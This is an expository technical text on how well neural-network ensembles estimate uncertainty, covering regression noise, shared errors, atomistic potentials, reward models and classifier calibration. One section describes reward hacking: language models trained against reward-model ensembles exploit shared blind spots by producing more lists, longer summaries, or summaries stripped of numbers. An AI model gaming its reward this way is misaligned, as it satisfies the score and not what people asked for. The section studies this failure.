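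To combine the members, the method treats the ensemble as an equal mixture of M Gaussian distributions. The mean of the mixture is the average of the $\mu_m$, and its variance is

$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{average predicted noise}} + \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M\bigl(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{squared spread}}.$$

Take the five predictions from the opening example, 10.2, 9.8, 10.1, 10.4 and 9.5, and suppose that the members also predict noise standard deviations of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8. The average squared noise is 1.02, and the squared spread, computed with a divisor of M, is 0.10. The total variance is therefore 1.12, and its square root is 1.06. The 90 percent interval is 10.0 ± 1.74, compared with 10.0 ± 0.52 from the spread alone. The noise alone would give ± 1.66, so disagreement contributes about 5 percent of the final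 width.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported good calibration for this total, and their squared-error experiment is evidence against using disagreement alone. Their 2017 paper therefore doesn't support error bars taken from the disagreement of five networks trained on squared error. The two methods are easy to confuse because people call both deep ensembles. Gillis and Trappenberg, who call deep ensembles the gold standard, define them as networks trained on the likelihood with both outputs. They add that the apparent advantage of ensembles narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated.

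In the earlier example with both target noise and shared error, the naive 90 percent interval from five members had 49 percent coverage. If the members predict the noise variance correctly, the mixture variance averages 1.20 against a squared error of 1.30, and coverage rises to about 88 percent. The remaining gap comes from the shared error, which the squared spread only partly compensates for.

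### When the learned noise is too small

The 88 percent figure depends on the members having learned the noise correctly. In *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, the forest biomass study mentioned earlier, Young and Keshav (2026) repeated the 2017 comparison on satellite measurements from Guaviare, Colombia. They trained five networks on each loss, ran the experiment with ten random seeds, and kept a buffer between training and test areas so that neighbouring measurements could not inflate the results.

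| Interval | Nominal coverage | Squared-error ensemble | Mean-variance ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 1 standard deviation | 68.3% | 41.8% | 71.4% |
| ± 2 standard deviations | 95.4% | 69.8% | 90.5% |
| ± 3 standard deviations | 99.7% | 82.3% | 96.5% |

Predicting the variance removed most of the undercoverage, but the three-standard-deviation intervals still missed 3.5 percent of the values instead of 0.3 percent. Young and Keshav attribute the remaining undercoverage to the networks, which cannot use nearby measurements. Heavy-tailed errors probably contribute too. The mean-variance ensemble covered slightly too many values at one standard deviation and too few at three, as Gaussian intervals do when large errors are more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts. Young and Keshav's own model, which does use nearby measurements, had the same pattern and covered 98.0 percent of the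 values at three standard deviations.

Larger networks can fail much more severely. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, explain why. The derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_m^2-(y-\mu_m)^2}{2\sigma_m^4}.$$

The derivative of the Gaussian negative log-likelihood with respect to the predicted variance $\sigma_m^2$ is zero when the variance equals the squared residual. A network with enough parameters to fit every training label, noise included, drives those residuals to zero. The derivative is then $1/(2\sigma_m^2)$, which is always positive and grows as the variance shrinks, so gradient descent keeps reducing the variance at an increasing rate until the network predicts almost no noise.

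Jordahn and colleagues trained single mean-variance networks and scored them before and after multiplying all the predicted variances by one constant, fitted on held-out data. The rescaling improved the negative log-likelihood from 27.4 to 3.37 for estimating age from photographs of faces, and from 281 to −1.94 for predicting one molecular energy. Before rescaling, the variances were far too small but often still ranked the inputs correctly, a fault that an ensemble's spread can also have.

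On Year Prediction MSD, by contrast, the score changed little, from 3.43 to 3.38. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that training on this dataset stopped before the network began to memorise the labels. A lack of memorisation may also explain the good 2017 result, which came from small networks with one hidden layer. Averaging over members would not correct a collapse in predicted noise, because every member has fitted the same labels and predicts too little noise.

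Changing the loss doesn't solve the problem. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), on networks that infer a simulator's parameters from its output, tested two losses meant to stop the variance from slowing the fit of the mean. Both left the predictions overconfident. The paper also tested a method that fits the variance to residuals on examples the mean had not trained on. The better of the two losses closed less than a tenth of the gap in log-likelihood to this method. The method was also overconfident when given residuals from the training examples, which suggests that reusing the data causes the overconfidence. Jordahn and colleagues, like Heskes in 1996, estimate the noise from held-out examples. They fit a simple variance predictor after training the mean, and on one molecular property, 200 examples were enough to beat networks that learned the mean and variance together.

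### Under-coverage without memorisation

A model can learn too narrow a range even when it is too small to memorise anything. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved this for quantile regression, which learns a limit that the target should stay below with a chosen probability $\alpha$. They considered the favourable case in which the true quantile is a linear function of $d$ Gaussian inputs and the model is also linear. With $n$ training examples, $d$ and $n$ both large and $d/n$ small, the coverage is approximately

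$$\alpha - \left(\alpha-\tfrac12\right)\frac dn$$

for any level above one half and any smooth noise distribution. With ten examples per input dimension, a nominal 90 percent limit covers about 86 percent.

The bias comes mainly from errors in the estimated coefficients, which put the limit too low at some inputs and too high at others. Their effects on coverage don't cancel. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the correct 90 percent limit is 1.28 above the mean. A learned limit that is 0.5 too low at half the inputs and 0.5 too high at the rest covers 78 percent of targets in the first half and 96 percent in the second, an average of 87 percent. Lowering the limit reduces coverage more than raising it by the same amount increases it, because the noise distribution is denser towards its centre.

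Neural networks did worse than the formula for linear models suggests. On a crime dataset with 1,599 training examples, nominal 90 percent limits covered 88.6 percent with a linear model, 76.5 percent with a small network and 63.1 percent with a wider one. When Bai and colleagues froze all but the last of the wide network's layers at their random initial values, coverage returned to 87.9 percent. On a bike-sharing dataset with 8,708 examples and only 18 inputs, the fully trained wide network covered 87.7 percent. Bai and colleagues also proved that in linear models with far more parameters than examples, gradient descent produces a limit that passes through the training labels and covers only about half of new values, whatever level the user requested.

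The theorem covers one-sided limits, and Bai and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that it extends to two-sided intervals. It also concerns quantiles rather than Gaussian variances. But the coefficient errors come from the limited sample. All members of a deep ensemble share that sample, so averaging them would not remove the errors.

### Weighting noise and disagreement separately

The mixture variance adds predicted noise and squared spread with equal weight, even though either can have the wrong scale. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, give each its own multiplier. In simplified form, their interval is

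$$\hat f(x) \pm \bigl(\gamma_1\,a(x) + \gamma_2\,e(x)\bigr),$$

where $a(x)$ is an estimated width for the noise and $e(x)$ is a width based on disagreement. The method tries more than 4,000 values of the ratio $\gamma_2/\gamma_1$. For each one, it finds the smallest $\gamma_1$ that gives the required coverage on held-out examples. It then keeps the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses.

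Azizi and colleagues compared CLEAR, which combines noise and disagreement, with methods that use only one of them, on 17 datasets at the 95 percent level. They scaled every method to the same coverage before comparing interval widths. On average, intervals based on noise alone were 28.3 percent wider than CLEAR's, and intervals based on disagreement alone were 17.5 percent wider. But when they fitted the noise model to the residuals of the ensemble's prediction instead of the raw targets, its intervals were only 3 percent wider than CLEAR's. Most of CLEAR's advantage over the first noise model therefore came from estimating the noise better rather than from adding disagreement.

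Those ensembles consisted mainly of tree-based models trained on resampled data. In a separate test with deep ensembles, CLEAR's intervals were 28.6 percent narrower than those from disagreement alone and 13.4 percent narrower than those from a neural network's noise estimate alone. The comparison equalises coverage, so the 28.6 percent difference measures a fault that no single multiplier can correct. A multiplier large enough to cover the targets where noise is large and the members agree makes intervals needlessly wide where the members disagree.

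In a case study on house prices in Ames, Iowa, the noise term mattered when the model used only two features per house but made little difference when it used all of them. With two features, much of the variation in price is unpredictable. At 90 percent nominal coverage, intervals based on disagreement alone averaged 107,880 dollars wide, while CLEAR's averaged 95,177 dollars and covered slightly more of the actual prices. With all the features, the average widths were 57,594 and 55,910 dollars.

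The fitted multipliers compensate for errors in the two estimates as well as weighting the two sources of uncertainty, so they do not measure how much noise there is. When Azizi and colleagues kept all the features but only 20 percent of the training data, CLEAR chose a ratio of 100, the largest in its search range, and multiplied the noise estimate by 0.01, even though having less training data does not make house prices less noisy. The multipliers can also overfit when the calibration set is small. All the calibration sets in the study had at least 150 examples.

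## Errors that all members share

A mean-variance network can in principle learn the target noise from its residuals, but an ensemble has no comparable way to learn the shared error $b(x)$. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* for models that score text, and the same algebra applies to regression. Suppose the true average were $f+h$ instead of $f$, for any function $h(x)$, and the shared error were $b-h$ instead of $b$. Each member's prediction, $f+b+\delta_m$, would be the same, and so would the spread and anything else calculated from the predictions, even though the ensemble's error would have changed by $h$. Only labels, or an assumption about $b$, can distinguish the two cases. Adding members of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of $f+b$ but no information about how much of it is $b$.

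Once labels are available, the shared error shows up as a correlation between the members' errors. If $b$ averages zero over the inputs and the labels have no noise, this correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{b^2}{b^2+v},$$

where $b^2$ is the average over inputs. Afrin and Shihab express its effect as an effective number of members,

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}.$$

The ensemble mean is as accurate as an average of $M_{\text{eff}}$ networks with independent errors. As M grows, $M_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.5, averaging a thousand networks is no more accurate than averaging two with independent errors. The ratio R of error to spread approaches $\sqrt{\rho/(1-\rho)}$, which is 1 at a correlation of 0.5, 3 at 0.9 and about 10 at 0.99.

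Members' errors correlate for several reasons. If the labels contain a mistake, every member learns it. All members also have the same gaps in their training data, and members with the same architecture tend to fill those gaps in the same way. In some ensembles, the members also share most of their parameters. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines a model that predicts a robot's movements with five small output heads on one recurrent network, so each member shares 89 percent of its parameters with the others. Replacing the heads with five separate networks improved the error-to-spread ratio by a factor of 2.0 for predictions 100 steps ahead, but that figure comes from only four independent trajectories. On a set of 20, the factor was 1.8 and coverage rose by 6 points. The separate networks still did not give a usable interval.

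### Neural network potentials

Neural network potentials are a good place to look for shared error because their labels contain almost no random noise. These models predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one from the atoms' positions. The labels come from quantum-mechanical calculations, most often density functional theory (DFT), and repeating a calculation gives practically the same answer. Most potentials ignore atoms beyond a cutoff distance, and the effect of those atoms can act like noise in the labels. Apart from that effect, an error much larger than the spread of the members' predictions must come from something the members have in common.

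Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, tested four systems: a pair of atoms, an aluminium surface, liquid water and a benzene molecule. They usually trained eight networks on the same data with different seeds. For the last three systems, they compared each force component's error with its spread across the networks.

Kahle and Zipoli trained the aluminium networks on simulations at 300 to 1,000 K, and the hardest test set came from 1,500 K. For water and benzene, they grouped the configurations by potential energy, trained on the lowest-energy group and tested on the others. They then looked for a multiple of the spread that would exceed 90 percent of the errors, and one that would exceed all of them.

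| System | Network type | Multiple that bounds 90% of errors | Multiple that bounds all errors | Implied ratio of shared error to seed variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium surface | DeePMD | 14 | 62 | 6.9 |
| Liquid water | DeePMD | 7.7 | none | 3.8 |
| Benzene | NequIP | 1.4 | 8.2 | 0.6 |

If the truth were exchangeable with eight Gaussian members, the 90 percent multiple would be 2.15. This figure comes from the t-distribution calculation used earlier, with M as the divisor in the spread, as in this study. The last column of the table converts the measured multiples into standard deviations in the same way. The conversion is only a rough guide because it assumes Gaussian errors and a constant ratio of shared error to seed variation.

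For aluminium and water, errors were typically about ten times the spread. A user who accepted aluminium forces with a spread below 10 meV/Å would have to expect errors of around 100 meV/Å. In water, no multiple of the spread could bound every error, because the networks sometimes all predicted the same wrong force. The benzene ensemble's spread was slightly too wide by the 2.15 standard, so it was not overconfident.

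These multiples reflect different degrees of extrapolation. The aluminium figure pools 100 snapshots at 1,500 K with 12 each at 300 K and 1,000 K, two temperatures that the training data covered. The benzene ensemble also used a different type of network from the others, and its labels came from a different quantum-mechanical method, so the comparison can't show why it did better.

Kahle and Zipoli also checked whether a large spread helps find large errors, which matters when researchers use the spread to choose new training data. For aluminium at 1,500 K, selecting force components with a large spread barely changed the distribution of errors, so choosing at random would have worked about as well. Selection helped more for water and benzene, though it also selected many accurate predictions. They advised calibrating the uncertainty threshold separately for each system and architecture.

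### A pair of atoms

The fourth system is simple enough to show how a shared error arises. Kahle and Zipoli trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 neurons to predict the energy of two atoms from the distance between them. The true energy followed a known formula, and the ten training points lay between about 0.35 and 0.45 nanometres.

Within that range, the eight networks were accurate. Outside it, they moved away from the true curve together, in a direction that depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. At long distances, networks with tanh or sigmoid activations predicted energies that were too low, while those with ReLU or CELU activations predicted energies that were too high. The ReLU and CELU networks probably did so because they continued the slope of the nearest training points. An ensemble whose members all use the same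 activation function would therefore have a small spread and a shared error whose sign depends on that function.

Kahle and Zipoli then gave each neuron a randomly chosen activation function. Predictions at long distances varied more, and their spread became a better guide to the error. At short distances the improvement was incomplete, because the mixed networks still tended to predict too shallow a slope.

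Kahle and Zipoli also tried Bayesian sampling, using a Monte Carlo method to draw 100 sets of weights instead of training networks separately. The method favoured weights that fitted the data well and were not too large, and it can find functions that ordinary training would rarely reach. The resulting uncertainty rose sharply on both sides of the training range and moderately in a sparsely sampled region within it. They judged this the best of the three approaches by comparing the curves, but did not measure coverage. Sampling was feasible because the network was tiny, and they left larger Bayesian potentials to future work.

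### Later results on atoms

Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues trained 30 networks on liquid silicon and directly measured the correlation between their errors on 1,000 other liquid configurations (*On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials*, 2023). The average correlation between two networks was 0.85. If the errors average zero and have equal variances, the 30 networks were equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, and the error of their average prediction should be about 2.4 times the spread.

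Lu and colleagues tried to reduce the correlation by giving each of eight ensembles its own 5,000 training configurations from a pool of 25,000. The correlation was 0.88, no lower than before. The samples all came from simulations of the same liquid, so they had the same gaps.

The ensemble did much worse on solid silicon. Errors reached about five times the spread, and the networks wrongly predicted that hexagonal diamond was more stable than ordinary diamond. For a crystal with a missing atom, the error in the formation energy was around 1 eV, and the true value was never inside the uncertainty band. As the atoms around the gap relaxed, the spread changed by more than a factor of two while the error stayed nearly constant, so a single multiplier could not have corrected the spread. These networks used the same NequIP software as the benzene ensemble, so using NequIP does not guarantee a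 good spread.

The study also found that the spread kept growing until the ensemble had about 30 members, at which point it was 2 to 2.5 times the spread of a four-member ensemble. If the predictions were Gaussian, the typical computed spread would grow by only about 22 percent. Occasional outlying networks, which a small ensemble often lacks, could account for the rest of the growth. Adding members can therefore improve an estimate of seed variation considerably and still leave it far below the error.

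More recent ensembles have similar problems. In *Providing Machine Learning Potentials with High Quality Uncertainty Estimates*, Sumer, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) trained nine networks, each with a different part of the data held out, and predicted the energies of 318 molecules. The error exceeded the ensemble's standard deviation for almost every molecule. A Bayesian network trained for comparison was about as accurate, but its standard deviation almost always exceeded the error. The researchers preferred this overestimate of uncertainty, but it is also poor calibration, since about a third of Gaussian errors should be larger than one standard deviation.

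The scale of the spread can also depend on properties of the system that users might not think to check, such as its size. In *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (2026), the ensemble uncertainty for a nickel-aluminium crystal grew about tenfold as the simulated crystal became larger. A learned correction removed most of this trend, but it also lowered the uncertainty for crystals with missing atoms, which the networks had not trained on. This made unfamiliar crystals harder to distinguish from familiar ones.

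Training can improve the spread if the objective includes it, as with the weather models trained on the CRPS. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) studies ensembles whose members share most of a network. Training them only for good energy uncertainties gave poor force uncertainties on almost every dataset. In one case, the force uncertainties were overconfident for boron and fluorine atoms but accurate for the rest of the material. Training on force uncertainty as well brought the correction factors much closer to 1, so an ensemble can come out of training nearly calibrated. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) still describes calibration as an open question and says the field has no established practice of publishing validated uncertainties with every model.

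### Making the members differ in more than their seeds

Mixing architectures is the natural extension of the experiment with mixed activation functions. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) combines large pretrained potentials with different designs. The ensemble's uncertainty had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the force error on a large test set of materials. Most points lay near the line where uncertainty equals error, over almost five orders of magnitude.

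A single model's own confidence score ranked the errors as well as the mixed ensemble did, also with a correlation of 0.87, but at any given score the error could vary by up to a factor of 100. So the mixed ensemble's advantage was in the size of its error bars, not their ranking. However, agreement with the diagonal supports the calibration of *raw* disagreement only if the uncertainty has not already been rescaled to fit the errors.

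Different architectures can still learn the same mistake from their labels. DFT is itself an approximation, and a potential that reproduces it perfectly has the same errors against experiment. *Errors that matter* (2026) notes that these errors are often the main reason simulations disagree with measurements, yet standard uncertainty estimates omit them. The researchers therefore train their ensemble on several versions of the quantum-mechanical calculation, then calibrate it on experimental data such as lattice constants and cohesive energies. The members now disagree where an ordinary ensemble would agree, and the experiments supply the outside information that Afrin and Shihab's proof requires.

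Ensemble members also share errors when the model is too simple to fit its labels, even with unlimited data. All members trained to the lowest loss then have the same remaining errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) builds an ensemble to represent this limitation instead of relying on seeds. The range between the lowest and highest predictions of 500 models excluded only 2.1 percent of the reference energies and 3.3 percent of the forces. These figures can't be compared directly with the coverage of a naive interval because they use the full range of a large ensemble, not a standard deviation.

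### The missing variation from the training sample

Part of the shared error depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles (Sluijterman et al.), described earlier, estimates this part by retraining on simulated targets.

The method was tested on simulated data so that the true function would be known. Random forests fitted to eight real datasets served as the truth, and 100 new training sets were simulated from each forest. Five networks were trained on each training set and used to build 80 percent confidence intervals for the true function. This made it possible to count, for each test input, how many of the 100 intervals contained the true value.

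The table gives the typical distance, in percentage points, between that count and the intended 80. This is the square root of the study's reported average squared difference, so it increases when intervals are too wide as well as when they are too narrow.

| Simulated dataset | Deviation, standard ensemble | Deviation, bootstrapped ensemble | Width, standard | Width, bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
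| Boston housing | 33 | 28 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Concrete | 29 | 16 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Energy | 26 | 20 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Kin8nm | 8 | 9 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Naval propulsion | 19 | 14 | 0.0014 | 0.0022 |
| Power plant | 35 | 29 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Yacht | 37 | 33 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Wine | 16 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The bootstrapped intervals were closer to the intended coverage on seven of the eight datasets but required 30 percent more training. Prediction intervals, which also include the noise the networks estimate, improved on six, though by smaller amounts. On Concrete, for example, the deviation fell from 12 points to 9.

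Ordinary resampling, in which each network trains on a random resample of the data, performed badly. The deviation on Concrete was 57 points, and prediction errors were often about 20 percent larger.

Sluijterman and colleagues measured how much variation a standard ensemble misses by comparing, on four of the datasets, 50 networks trained on identical targets with 50 trained on freshly simulated ones. Seeds alone produced between 50 and 63 percent of the total variance. Averaging reduces only the seed part, so the training sample would account for 75 to 84 percent of the variance that remains in the mean of five networks.

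The standard interval uses the spread of individual members, which overstates the seed variation left in their average. On these four datasets, that excess offsets much or all of the variation that the spread misses. Calculated from the average variances, the standard deviation of the ensemble mean is about equal to the spread on Boston housing and Kin8nm, 14 percent larger on Energy and 24 percent larger on Concrete.

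Such small differences can't explain a typical deviation of 33 points on Boston housing. The more likely cause is bias, a consistent error that remains when both the seed and the sample change. Sluijterman and colleagues found large biases at some inputs. However, they assume there is no bias when they prove that their method's intervals reach at least the nominal coverage.

The sampling error shrinks slowly with more data. In a simulation based on a large protein dataset, it exceeded the seed variation with fewer than 5,000 training examples. It then fell roughly as $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ examples, instead of the $1/N$ expected from classical statistics.

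### What the spread measures in very large networks

Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) ask what the members of an ensemble of such networks disagree about. They study random-feature models, which resemble networks that train only the last layer and leave the earlier layers at their random initial values. Each member fits the same $N$ training examples exactly, using its own $D > N$ random features.

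Their main theorem says that the average of infinitely many such members equals a single model of infinite width, at every input. Call this model $f_\infty$. The variance between members is then

$$v(x) = \mathbb E\bigl[(f_m(x)-f_\infty(x))^2\bigr].$$

The ensemble variance measures how much a member's prediction would be expected to change if the member became infinitely wide. It does not measure the error that all members share, which is the difference between the infinite-width prediction $f_\infty$ and the truth.

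There is a special case in which the spread has a more familiar meaning. If the random features follow a Gaussian distribution,

$$v(x) = r^2(x)\,\frac{\lVert f_\infty\rVert^2}{D-N-1},$$

where $\lVert f_\infty\rVert$ measures the complexity of the infinite-width model and $r^2(x)$ is the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method. This uncertainty depends on where the training inputs lie and is typically larger far from them. The spread then ranks inputs as a Bayesian would.

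But the spread still depends on the width of the network. With 1,000 training examples, increasing the number of features from 2,000 to 10,000 cuts the spread to a third. The infinite-width model stays the same, so the error of a large ensemble hardly changes. An ensemble that was calibrated at 2,000 features would therefore be badly overconfident at 10,000.

Without the Gaussian assumption, even the ensemble's uncertainty ranking can differ from the Bayesian one. Dern and colleagues showed this with ReLU features and six training points, where the ensemble and Bayesian uncertainties had clearly different shapes.

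The theorem requires features without very heavy tails and training without regularisation, though it holds approximately when regularisation is weak. Its largest limitation is that real networks also learn their features. Dern and colleagues tested ordinary networks on California house prices and found a similar but less pronounced pattern, with large ensembles behaving much like single large networks. Abe and colleagues had reported in 2022 that the predictions of an ensemble and one wider network were strongly correlated at individual inputs, including unfamiliar ones. This supports interpreting the spread as sensitivity to capacity but doesn't rule out that it also correlates with error.

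In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) observes that ensemble members barely disagree if each is itself an average of many networks. Averaging $K$ networks per member reduces the variance between members from $v$ to $v/K$ but leaves their shared error unchanged. When Kirsch fitted a sine curve from four training points, the disagreement nearly vanished as the number of networks per member grew from one to 64, even between the training points, where the data barely constrained the curve.

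Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act as such a group, because its layers average over many units. In ensembles of ten handwritten-digit classifiers, disagreement fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. The wider ensembles were slightly better at telling pictures of clothing from digits, so less disagreement did not mean a worse ranking. Kirsch also extracted ten different subnetworks from one wide network and recovered much of the lost disagreement. He notes that this is consistent with his explanation but does not prove it.

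Kirsch points to the neural tangent kernel, a theory of infinitely wide networks, as possible theoretical support, though he calls the connection speculative. On his account, all initialisations lead to the same predictions in this limit. However, the networks agree everywhere only if their outputs before training are negligible. With the usual random initialisation, some of the initial differences can survive away from the training data, so networks can still disagree at infinite width.

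### Reward models that agree on flawed answers

Shared errors can cause problems in the training of language models. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate a response to a prompt, and developers train a language model to produce responses that score highly. If the reward model has a blind spot, the language model can learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members have different blind spots.

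Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this on models that are small by current standards, with up to 3 billion parameters. They pretrained five models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences. The resulting 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two models with different pretraining scored different summaries highest out of 16 candidates more than half the time.

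This diversity improved the results. The researchers generated many summaries for each text, kept the one with the highest reward, and used a larger reward model to compare it with the original model's output. The chosen summary scored higher 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with five that shared their pretraining, and 90 percent with five that had separate pretraining.

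The members also shared some preferences, and training amplified them. In the original preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After the assistant was trained against the ensemble, roughly half of its responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the goal was factual accuracy, however, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual mistakes. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average reward, a common way to penalise uncertain responses, can't prevent such failures when every member gives the flawed response a high score.

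*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this result mathematically. As an ensemble of reward models grows, the language model trained on it converges to the model that is optimal for their average reward. This is the desired model if the reward models' errors are independent and unbiased, but if they share a bias, the language model converges just as reliably to one with that bias.

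Reward models can disagree even when they share nearly all their parameters. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten output heads on one frozen language model, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and found that they disagreed meaningfully about the same responses. Such disagreement shows that the preference data don't fully determine the reward. But if the underlying model fails to represent some quality of a response, disagreement among the heads can't reveal the omission, because all ten use the same internal features.

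Afrin and Shihab estimated how much independent information a panel of reward models provides. In their tests, four models provided about as much as 1.5 independent ones. The average correlation between errors was about 0.56 by their formula, so a panel of similar models, however large, would provide at most as much as 1.8 independent ones.

They also tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with known answers. Each panel chose among 32 attempts by a small language model that rarely solved the problems. The plain average of the five selected a correct answer for 10.0 percent of the problems, and a rule that penalised disagreement did so for 10.8 percent, a difference of one problem out of 120.

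The estimate of 1.5 independent models may be too low. To measure errors without known answers, Afrin and Shihab used another learned model as the reference. Any random error in that reference appears as an error shared by the whole panel, which raises the measured correlation. They prove that two references with independent errors would remove this effect, but the rankings from the two references they compared on open-ended prompts had a correlation of −0.21.

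## Disagreement between class probabilities

A classifier outputs a probability for each class, so a single network can express target noise. If 70 percent of patients with a given kind of scan have a disease, the usual training loss is lowest when the network outputs a disease probability of 0.7 for those scans. An ensemble of classifiers is therefore closer to an ensemble of mean-variance networks than to one trained on squared error. Its members can still disagree, and the size of that disagreement does not necessarily match their errors.

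### Splitting the entropy

Let $p_{m,k}(x)$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$. The ensemble's prediction is the average

$$\bar p_k(x) = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k}(x).$$

The usual measure of how uncertain a set of probabilities is, the entropy, is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k\ln p_k.$$

It is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

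$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{members' average entropy}} + \underbrace{D}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

The second part, $D$, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the members, which many papers call mutual information. It is never negative, because entropy is concave, and it is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. The split resembles the one in regression, where the mixture variance is the squared spread plus the average predicted noise.

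Suppose there are two classes, and two ensemble members give the first class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The mean probability is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.611 nats. The members' own entropies are 0.325 and 0.693 nats, which average 0.509. The disagreement is the difference between 0.611 and 0.509, or 0.102 nats.

For two classes and small differences between members, $D$ is approximately the variance of their probabilities divided by $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. In the example, this gives 0.04/0.42, or 0.095. Some researchers use the standard deviation of the probabilities instead, which usually ranks samples in nearly the same order. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two measures was between 0.86 and 0.98 for deep ensembles and Bayesian networks.

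A disagreement of 0.10 nats does not mean a 10 percent chance of error. The table shows two-member ensembles in a two-class problem. Its last column gives the probability that the more likely class is wrong, assuming the averaged prediction is calibrated.

| Members' probabilities | Mean | Average entropy | Disagreement | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0 | 30% |
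| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 30% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.99 and 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 13% |
| 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |

Predictions with the same error probability can have very different disagreements. If two members both assign probability 0.5 to each of two classes, their disagreement is zero. Disagreement can also exceed 1. If five members are each certain of a different class, it is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. If all members confidently predict the same wrong class, both parts of the entropy are near zero, just as a shared error in regression leaves the spread unchanged.

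### Why averaging lowers confidence

The highest probability in a prediction is its confidence. No member can give the ensemble's chosen class a higher probability than it gives its own top class. Averaging over members gives

$$\max_k \bar p_k \;\le\; \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k p_{m,k},$$

so the ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. The two sides are equal only when all members have the same top class. If one member gives two classes 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the members' average confidence is 0.85 and the ensemble's is 0.55.

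Averaging usually raises accuracy. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, prove that if average confidence equals accuracy both for every member and for the ensemble, then the ensemble is no more accurate than its average member. So if calibrated members are right 70 percent of the time and their ensemble 75 percent of the time, the ensemble is underconfident by at least 5 points.

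In a simulation by Wu and Gales, an ensemble is miscalibrated even though its ten members are perfectly calibrated. Each member sorts the inputs into random pairs and predicts the pair's average class probabilities for both inputs. Each member is calibrated because its prediction is correct on average for every pair. But the members use different pairs, so the average of their predictions for an input lies roughly halfway between that input's true probabilities and the average over all inputs. With four equally common classes, the ensemble predicts about 0.525 for a class with a true probability of 0.8, which is halfway between 0.8 and the overall average of 0.25.

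Wu and Gales also trained ten networks for each of four designs on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. They corrected the ensemble with temperature scaling, dividing the logits (the scores that a network converts into probabilities) by a constant T fitted on 5,000 held-out images. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. All values are percentages.

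| Network | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, single | ECE, ensemble | ECE, corrected ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42.1 | 49.2 | 2.9 | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| DenseNet-100 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 11.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.9 | 82.7 | 9.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Wide ResNet | 80.1 | 83.5 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The DenseNets were overconfident, and averaging happened to remove most of the excess. LeNet, an older and smaller design, was nearly calibrated before averaging, which quadrupled its calibration error. Many uncorrected ensembles are thus well calibrated because averaging lowers confidence by about as much as their members are overconfident, so their calibration depends on how overconfident the members are.

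An averaged prediction can be miscalibrated even when its members are corrected first. Wu and Gales corrected four ensembles separately, one for each design, and then averaged them with equal weights. The combined prediction had a calibration error of 12.2 percent. Fitting one further temperature to it reduced the error to 2.2 percent.

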